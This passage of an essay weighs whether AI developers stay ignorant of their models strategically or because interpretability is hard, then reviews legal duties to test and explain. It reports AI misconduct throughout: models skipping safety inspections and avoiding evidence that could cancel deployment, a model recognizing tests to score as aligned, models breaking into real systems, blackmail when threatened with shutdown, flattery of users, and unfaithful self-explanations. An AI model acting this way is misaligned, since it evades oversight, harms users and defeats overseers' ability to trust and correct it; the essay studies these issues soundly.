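This is odd because the models nearly always justified their choices by expected value. If a problem would certainly cause a failure after launch, inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. An inspection is therefore worth 15 points on average when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. A model maximizing its points would almost always skip an expensive inspection at 10% and never skip one at 70%. The severity of the harm had a large effect on the models' choices but didn't change the points. The models may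 have been acting to reduce harm rather than to maximize points, which would be reassuring, but then their stated reasons are a poor guide to their behavior.

Tafveez also tested for strategic ignorance by telling models that they would have to fix any problem they found. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no duties. When they had to fix problems and the deployment could be delayed or cancelled, o3's inspection rate fell to 40% and Sonnet 4.6's to 90%, while the other two still always inspected. Without the threat of cancellation, the rates recovered to 86% and 96%. So the duty itself mostly didn't deter the models, though o3 did avoid evidence that could get the deployment cancelled.

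Deducting 60 points for an inspection had a much larger effect, cutting the inspection rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Skipping the inspection was sometimes the better choice for the score, and models doing real work may behave differently. But a developer that rewards its agents for finishing quickly could end up with many skipped checks even though no person decided to skip them. When the deduction was large, adding a duty to fix problems made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, perhaps because it made the check look like part of the procedure. For those two models at least, a developer might get more checks by writing them into the task than by letting the agent decide whether to make them.

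## What AI developers gain by understanding their models

An AI agent that skips safety checks can drive away its developer's customers as well as harm strangers, so the developer has a commercial reason to find out why it skips them. If a business buys an agent for customer support and the agent invents a refund policy, the business will probably notice within days and may switch to a rival's product. By contrast, the harm from the solvents in Wagner's research appeared decades later, in people who couldn't trace it.

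Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* makes a commercial case for studying how models work internally. He writes that many financial and safety-critical businesses don't use AI models because nobody can put firm limits on the models' mistakes. A developer that could set those limits would have these customers to itself. He told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", and that if they disliked the idea, they should invest more in interpretability too. If he is right, the same competition that shortens pre-release testing will also push developers to understand their models.

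Fortune (2026) points out that many of the steps Anthropic took to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want anyway. But much of that work consists of training and filters, so we can't tell from the company's sales how much it is worth to understand the models' internals.

### Four ways that understanding can pay

When a developer doesn't know why its model misbehaves, it has to guess which part of the training to change, retrain the model and check whether the problem is gone. Knowing the cause reduces the guessing. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, looked for such causes in models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data as well as its weights. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual examples in the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer, then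 tested fixes aimed at those examples while keeping the training's wider improvements. Both organizations benefit from a good result, and a frontier developer would have far more data to search.

Developers can sometimes correct a behavior without retraining the model. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 questions in a two-choice set correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about the same as guessing. It didn't refuse, so an innocent user whose question sounded sinister could have received a wrong answer with no warning.

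The researchers found that internal signals for "harm" and "refusal" combined to stop the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal signal restored its accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that they had found the cause, though Goel and colleagues present the result as preliminary, not as a fix for the product. Turning down the same signal in a deployed model could well make it more willing to help people who actually intend harm.

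Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught a problem before release that rerunning the company's existing tests would not have revealed. On those tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the 8% figure is imprecise, but it was clearly a better guide than 0%.

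Winning customers in regulated industries is the least documented benefit. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so they can't use an unexplainable model, however accurate it is. He describes winning such customers as a plan and doesn't name any. Public examples of a frontier developer winning a sale because it could explain its model's internals are hard to find. Lenders also have simpler scoring formulas that they can already explain, so a language model would have to be explainable and noticeably better than those formulas.

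Failing to understand a model can also hurt its developer. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem came to light through users' complaints. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* attributes the problem to OpenAI's lack of insight into what the training was changing inside the model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells interpretability tools, and the episode doesn't prove that those tools would have caught the flattery in time.

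### What the frontier developers do

Anthropic's interpretability team may be the best known. Amodei's essay set the team the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term aim was a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable version within five to ten years, or by 2035 at the latest. But he thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he found it unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

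It will be difficult to tell whether Anthropic has met the 2027 goal of having a method that detects most of a model's problems, because that requires knowing how many problems the model has.

The team has since turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says it is concentrating on detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on tracing unwanted behavior to its root cause. Both became more urgent in 2026. Claude models broke into real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know why. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

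Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025 and now measures progress by whether a method helps with a concrete task. Nanda and colleagues gave the Sonnet 4.5 audit as their leading example. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said simple steering had worked better in that audit than more complex methods.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its models had caused security breaches, and its leaders, including Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. They considered buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but Goodfire reportedly turned them down. A price above $5 billion suggests that OpenAI expected understanding its models to be valuable, although some of the money would have paid for scarce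 researchers.

Goodfire is one of four organizations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That makes it weak as independent oversight, but it is decent evidence that OpenAI wants to understand its models.

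Developers also use interpretability in the assessments they publish with new models. *White-Box Interpretability* summarizes how Anthropic did this in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system searched records of the model's training for unusually strong internal signals and found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. In one case, a signal researchers had labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label is the researchers' interpretation and doesn't show that the model felt anything.

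The system flagged records in which a signal was in its top 1%. Such a threshold produces 10,000 flags per million records whether or not anything is wrong, so investigators can use the flags to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how much misbehavior there is.

Figures for the size of these teams are scarce, and interpretability's share of total research spending is even harder to find. Author lists are only a rough guide to team size. A major study of Claude's internals that Anthropic published in March 2025 had 27 authors, and DeepMind's announcement had eight. If each researcher cost $2 million a year, a team of 100 would cost $2 billion over a decade, or about a quarter of one percent of the $750 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. This leaves out the computing power the researchers would use, and the $750 billion also pays for serving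 customers. Still, wages are clearly not what stops a frontier developer from hiring a much larger team. A shortage of good researchers might stop it, as might doubts about whether more of them would speed up progress.

### How far the methods reach

Researchers can now answer many narrow questions about a model. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates an internal representation of Texas before it produces "Austin", and Anthropic's researchers can observe that step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved technique for reading which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. In their tests, it detected intermediate steps like this one more reliably than earlier versions.

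The methods are much worse at covering a whole model. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that identifies combinations of neurons corresponding to recognizable concepts, and found more than 30 million such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3% of them. They probably found the most common ones first, so these may account for much of what the model normally does. But a dangerous tendency that appears only in rare situations is likely to involve concepts they haven't found.

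Sparse autoencoders also disappointed DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 working on them. The team expected a detector built from the readable concepts that autoencoders extract to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but it mostly did not. Using the concepts to make a model forget selected knowledge also gave poor results. The team concluded that it had learned little in the first six months because it was measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the model's internal activity, without checking whether this helped with anything. It still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

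Nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has no hidden flaws. In an experiment Amodei describes, one group deliberately gave a model a behavioral flaw and several other groups tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But the groups knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too weak.

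A developer that can't say why its model fails at a specific, repeatable task may well be able to find out. The same goes for a developer that reports an excellent safety score without checking whether the model recognized the test. It is harder to tell whether a developer could find the causes of a behavior that emerges from a whole training run, because Goodfire's success on Ai2's models may not carry over to much larger ones. No one can yet completely explain a frontier model or guarantee that it contains no dangerous tendency.

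Some developers may be able to avoid these questions by using training to remove the problem. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on its own to reduce ten types of failure in other models, including deception and breaches of privacy. It improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. If this always worked, a developer could repair a model without learning what was wrong with it. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a reason for caution, because its scores also improved, but the improvement was partly an illusion that could only be exposed by examining the model's internals.

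### What each explanation predicts

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people who could foresee harmful AI behavior, given time and resources, have the least incentive to do so. If this lack of incentive is the main reason AI companies don't understand their models, we should expect them to behave differently from companies that are trying to solve a hard problem.

| | If ignorance is strategic | If the problem is hard | The record so far |
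|---|---|---|---|
| Who studies internals | Mostly outsiders | Mostly developers, who have the models | Favors difficulty |
| What stays unexplained | Questions with damaging answers | Damaging and harmless questions alike | Favors difficulty for internals, less so for effects on users |
| What developers publish | Flattering results | Failures as well as successes | Mixed, but leans toward difficulty |
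| When a method becomes cheap | They leave it unused | They adopt it quickly | Favors difficulty, on thin evidence |
| After an embarrassing incident | They study less | They study more | Favors difficulty |

AI developers do a large share of interpretability research themselves. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with academics on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out what the field still can't do. By contrast, chemical makers left most of the published human studies of their products to universities.

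AI developers can't fully explain even their models' strengths, such as writing good software. They would love to, because the explanation might help them build better models. A company avoiding bad news would have no reason to stay ignorant of what its product does well. This is probably the strongest single argument that most ignorance of model internals is not strategic.

The explanation that the research is too difficult doesn't apply to research on users. Finding out whether a companion app makes people lonelier requires a large, careful study but no scientific breakthrough, and the answer could be costly for the company that sells the app. Economists also know how to study AI's economic harms, which OpenAI is reportedly reluctant to publish on. A fair test of whether incentives discourage research would compare questions of similar difficulty, some with damaging answers and some without,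 but nobody seems to have done this systematically.

Anthropic listed 13 items on its interpretability site for 2024 and 18 for the first eleven months of 2025, though many were short notes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their improved tool. Outsiders still can't use it on Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, and the public demonstration runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, even though it was reportedly reluctant to release findings that made Gemini look bad.

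Developers' openness about their methods for understanding models also counts against the business case, because a company that expected those methods to win customers would be unlikely to share them with rivals. Either the commercial advantage is still small, or developers think they gain more from the reputation, recruits and help from other researchers that sharing brings.

Anthropic used simple steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and by 2026 it was automatically searching training records for suspicious signals. Anthropic is unusually committed to the subject, though, so its apparently quick adoption may not be typical. Developers' reaction to the break-ins of 2026 is easier to compare with earlier cases. Meta restricted what its researchers could study after its research on teenagers leaked. By contrast, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic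 assigned more of its interpretability team to investigations and OpenAI tried to buy an interpretability company. They may have reacted differently because outsiders had already seen what the models did, so not knowing the cause no longer protected the companies.

### Publishing bad news about one's own model

Anthropic has published several findings that a strategically ignorant company would have avoided. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. It attributes them to poor operational security and two problems with the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's *Alignment* page lists another report, from October 2026, on unintended actions by Claude in tests and inside the company.

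Disclosing the break-ins is weaker evidence of candor than disclosing findings from private tests, because the organizations that the models broke into could have revealed the break-ins themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own account of another incident that August. Without Anthropic's disclosures, nobody outside the company would have known that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading, or that an earlier Claude model had resorted to blackmail in a test when threatened with shutdown.

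Publishing such findings exposes a developer to legal and reputational risk. Anthropic acknowledged that it had described both of the models' problems in earlier assessments, which a plaintiff's lawyer would want to cite as evidence of what the company knew. Goodfire uses the blackmail finding in its marketing as an example of what goes wrong when developers don't understand their models.

Critics also doubt Anthropic's motives. Fortune called Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI partly a "marketing message" because its remedies match the way Anthropic already sells itself, though the magazine didn't think he was insincere. Whether the critics are right matters little to the question of strategic ignorance, because if bad findings help sell Claude to cautious businesses, Anthropic has even more reason to look for them. It matters more to which findings Anthropic leaves out, since a company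 that publishes for marketing reasons will choose alarming findings that make its models seem powerful over dull ones that make them seem defective.

DeepMind's researchers got a mixed reception for admitting that their earlier approach had fallen short. One longtime skeptic thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly", but added that the failure had been entirely foreseeable. Another commenter complained that the field seemed to have given up on deep understanding.

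OpenAI faces a different complaint, that it lets outsiders see too little. In September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall well short of this. Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

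### Who notices the fault

Understanding a model can save its developer money. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes its customers' files, and the customers who leave as a result cost the developer $40 million a year. An investigation would cost $5 million and have a 50% chance of finding the cause, which the developer could then fix for free. In the first year, the investigation would be worth $15 million on average (0.5 × 40 − 5), so even a developer that cared only about money would do it.

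The other product is a companion app that agrees with whatever lonely users tell it. They enjoy this and stay subscribed, which brings in an extra $40 million a year, and any harm to them is slow and hard to trace. Suppose the same investigation has the same chance of finding the mechanism, and the developer would then feel obliged to remove it. The investigation costs the developer $25 million on average (5 + 0.5 × 40). If the developer would keep the mechanism anyway, it loses the $5 million and creates a record that could hurt it in court.

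A developer benefits from understanding its model when paying customers notice the faults, when an accident would be public, or when it has to convince a buyer or regulator that the model is safe. It can gain from ignorance when the fault is profitable, the people harmed can't trace the cause, and no outsider can inspect the model. Most of the faults that interpretability teams have investigated so far seem to be ones developers want to fix.

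If better methods made the investigation free, the coding agent's developer would gain another $5 million, but the companion app's developer would still expect to lose $20 million by investigating. Today, difficulty is a good explanation for most of what developers don't know about their models' internals. That explanation will weaken as the tools get cheaper, and a developer that still can't explain a profitable fault will find it harder to argue that nobody could have found the cause.

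## What legal duties to test, explain and disclose change

When investigating a profitable fault would lose a developer money, the law can give it a reason to investigate by making it more expensive not to. In the example of the untested product, testing cost the company $37 million, while not testing cost it only $10 million on average because victims could seldom prove their case without the company's help. Suppose courts start to presume that a company that ran no test is at fault, so that victims win 60% of the time. Not testing would then cost the company $60 million on average, which is more than testing costs, so the company would test.

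This assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a test. Suppose the company can also run a token test that costs $0.5 million, finds the flaw one time in ten, and still frees the company from the presumption. If the token test misses the flaw, victims go back to winning 10% of the time.

| Expected cost, $ million | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 60 | 100 |
| Token test | 13 | 94 |
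| Full test | 37 | 40 |

The company chooses the token test, which leaves society hardly better off than no test would. So a legal duty to test may do very little if companies can decide what satisfies it.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the rule's requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to give the principal reasons but sets no fixed number.

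A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* gives the official example, in which a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The duty therefore requires a lender to know little more than which factors mattered most.

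This is easy with a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose successful applicants typically get 45 points for length of residence and 35 for income, and someone gets 20 and 30. That person fell short by 25 points on residence and 5 on income, so the notice lists residence first.

Machine learning makes the ranking harder because factors can interact. Some lenders and their suppliers deal with this by restricting the model. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, patented a neural network in which each factor can push the score in only one direction, so that the lender can rank the factors much as it would on a scorecard. Others use a more flexible model and calculate the reasons afterwards, often with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added.

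Suppose heavy debt alone adds 10 points of risk, a short credit history alone adds none, and the two together add 40. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The short history adds 0 or 30, so its value is 15. A simpler method that adds each factor separately to a clean application would give the short history no weight. Neither calculation contains a mistake, but a notice based on Shapley values would list both factors as reasons, while one based on the simpler method would list only debt.

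The duty gave lenders a reason to pay for such tools, though a lender also wants to know whether its model is turning away good customers.

In 2022, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use the excuse that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. Lawyers writing on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and warned that buying a model from someone else would not excuse them. In 2023, the bureau added that checking a reason on its sample form would often not be enough.

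The CFPB withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but they only interpreted the duty, which remains in the act and the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal. Liput writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) that the bureau restated its old position in May 2026, but this is hard to confirm. Whether or not it did, a lender that can't explain its model's refusals is still breaking the law.

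In one of its 2026 changes, the bureau removed the provisions on disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that treats everyone alike hurts one group much more than another. A lender that tests its model for disparate impact now faces less risk under federal credit law if it finds any. But it also gains much less from knowing, so it has less reason to test.

Lenders can meet Colorado's requirements with even less understanding of their models. From January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI, show customers the data behind a refusal, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The right to see and correct data should help someone whose file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. But it won't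 reveal when a model treats accurate data strangely, because a bank can hand over the data without knowing how the model used them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools unless an auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

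For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators visited the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't check. An employer with no audit on its website might be exempt, waiting for an auditor, or not using such a tool. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are breaking the law.

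The study also argues that employers have a strong incentive for "deliberate ignorance". It puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. If publishing a poor result adds a 5% chance of a $15 million lawsuit, the expected cost is $750,000. An employer would then save money by publishing nothing, even if the city fined it the maximum every day. The real maximum may be higher, because the law doesn't say whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

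Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept the result to themselves, which is secrecy rather than ignorance. This would help explain why nearly all the published audits looked good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly every published ratio was above that. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not itself prohibit a low one.

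An audit can also miss the bias it is meant to detect. For tools that give candidates a score, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at an AI auditing company, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the score distribution.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. A better measure would use the employer's actual cutoff.

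According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer usually leases its software from a vendor, so the employer and its auditor may both be unable to examine how it works. They can calculate selection rates without knowing this, so even a proper audit gives them little information about why the tool favors one group.

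Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had located 116 audits by early November 2024, with considerable difficulty (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The first official review criticized the city more than employers. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

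The agency mostly waited for complaints, and very few came. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. When complaints don't get through, a regulator can easily assume that people are satisfied. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the agency hadn't checked whether its complaint system worked, and seldom used the city's technical experts despite knowing it lacked expertise. There is no evidence that anyone at the agency wanted these failures, and it agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

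In response to the review, DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing bias audits, to find gaps before the city does. This could well improve the audits, but it would also keep the record of their flaws confidential.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. Other states have avoided mandatory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require them to test for one. Employers therefore have a reason to look only if applicants can prove the effect, which is difficult for someone who sees a single rejection letter and no statistics.

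Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires written notice to applicants. Cunningham and Witt point out that courts there may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination lawsuits. This could give careful employers more reason to test, since the results might help them in court.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes what victims have to prove. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

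Under Article 9, once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective. This works well against a company that hides a study. But the order covers only evidence the company has at its disposal, so a company that never ran the study can comply without disclosing anything.

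Article 10 also helps victims who still face excessive difficulty proving their case after disclosure, particularly because the product is technically or scientifically complex. If they show that a defect or causation is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's preamble applies this to AI and says that victims need not explain how the system works to show that difficulty. Under Article 10, the court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule much like the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which is easier if it has test records.

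In the untested product example, these rules would raise the victims' chance of winning without the company's evidence. The company would test if that chance rose from 10% to more than 37%. It is too early to say how far the directive will raise that chance, because this depends on what national judges accept as "likely". Someone hurt by a slow, common harm that nobody has studied may have trouble meeting even that standard.

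The provision most relevant to strategic ignorance is Article 11, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. The preamble defines this as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The rule is close to Wagner's distinction because it excuses irreducible ignorance but not preventable ignorance.

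The defense also depends on what was discoverable while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may control it for years. If a fault is undiscoverable in 2027 but a new method would expose it in 2029, a developer still running the model in 2029 could lose the defense.

But the rule gives developers much more reason to use existing methods than to invent new ones. Frontier developers employ most of the experts, so their choice of research partly determines what science can discover. A developer that pays for a breakthrough in interpretability makes it harder for itself and all its rivals to argue that a fault was undiscoverable. Member countries may drop the defense, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. Doing so would remove this disincentive but would also make developers pay for faults that nobody could have found.

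The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. An unfair loan refusal would not count, nor would loneliness from a companion app unless it led to a recognized illness. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims whose claims depend on fault, but abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

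### What frontier AI laws require developers to know

The three main laws on frontier models require a developer to know, or at least report, how its model behaves and what the company does about the risks, but none requires the developer to explain what happens inside the model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Knowledge of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Not required |
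| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must also document their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimize for, which they already know. The documentation doesn't have to cover what the model learned as a result.

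A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can comply. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks before release and keep assessing them afterwards, using methods such as red-teaming and simulations. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The act could eventually require interpretability work without being amended. Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", so if examining a model's internals becomes a standard part of a good evaluation, a developer that tests only behavior may not meet the requirement. As with the defense in the Product Liability Directive, the standard depends on research that developers largely control.

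California's law relies more on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own framework, which is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer can lower its risk of a fine in California by committing to less in its framework, though anyone can compare that framework with those of its rivals.

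Developers must report a critical incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer of these incidents and so have fewer to report. Chemical makers faced a similar incentive when federal law required them to report adverse findings but seldom required them to look for any.

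The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can't comply with such a rule without forming some view of the risk. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. According to the compliance company GLACIS (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027.

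Published frameworks might still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards carry some legal weight in the United States, because judges ask what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, even though few tugs had one. If several developers' frameworks include a certain test, a developer that skips it would have trouble arguing that the test is unreasonable.

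Kierans and colleagues also think thorough documentation lowers a developer's exposure to liability. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records help nuclear operators. Ramakrishnan, however, expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The nuclear evidence may not apply well to other developers, because nuclear operators already have inspectors on site and would struggle to claim they hadn't looked for risks. Records probably help most where the law already requires everyone to keep them.

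### How a duty to explain a model could fail

None of these laws covers internals, but a new one could require developers to explain, before release, why their models behave as they do. Credit law suggests that such a duty can work for a model with a few dozen inputs and one output. Explaining a frontier model is much harder, and developers could formally comply without understanding much.

An explanation can be plausible but untrue. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the standard method of carrying the one. But the researchers found that one set of calculations inside the model had estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. Most readers would have accepted the model's account, and so would a regulator who couldn't see its internals.

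A company could also mislead a regulator on purpose. Many explanation tools work by altering the details of a case and observing how the output changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can be built to exploit this. Its example model used race to decide real cases but a harmless factor to decide the artificial cases that the tools create, so the tools often reported that the harmless factor explained its decisions. A lender would have to be quite brazen to do this, but a company could mislead people almost as well by trying several legitimate explanation methods and submitting the most flattering result.

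Developers could also choose which behaviors to explain. A rule that requires explanations of "important behaviors" would probably produce good accounts of how a model does arithmetic and very little about why a companion app agrees with lonely users. Letting the regulator choose the questions would help if its staff knew what to ask, but New York City's experience suggests we shouldn't assume they would.

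A strict duty to explain might lead companies to use simpler models that do their job less well. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year, each for $10,000, and switching to an explainable model raises the default rate from 4% to 4.5%. That means 500 more defaults and up to $5 million in extra losses. The losses may be smaller in practice. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on the kind of data lenders use. But a frontier developer may have no simpler model to switch to, because no simple formula can write software or hold a conversation.

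The worst problem is that a law could require something nobody can yet do, such as completely explaining a frontier model. Enforcing the requirement would in effect ban such models. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants one should debate it openly. If the requirement weren't enforced, companies would learn to produce, and regulators to accept, documents that both knew were inadequate.

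Something like this happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that people in the system followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. A rule that is impossible to meet would leave people almost no choice but to do the same.

Toxicology offers a more realistic model. For ethical reasons, scientists can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, so they test it on animals. Wagner explains that considerable uncertainty remains about how far the results apply to humans. Regulators can still require the animal study without asking the manufacturer to settle a question that scientists can't answer.

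### Requiring an investigation instead

For a frontier model, a duty to investigate and report would require something developers can actually do. Under a duty to explain, by contrast, the developer of the coding agent that sometimes deletes its customers' files has to say why a particular deletion happened. The developer might answer that the customer's instructions were ambiguous. That could be true, but nobody outside the company could easily check.

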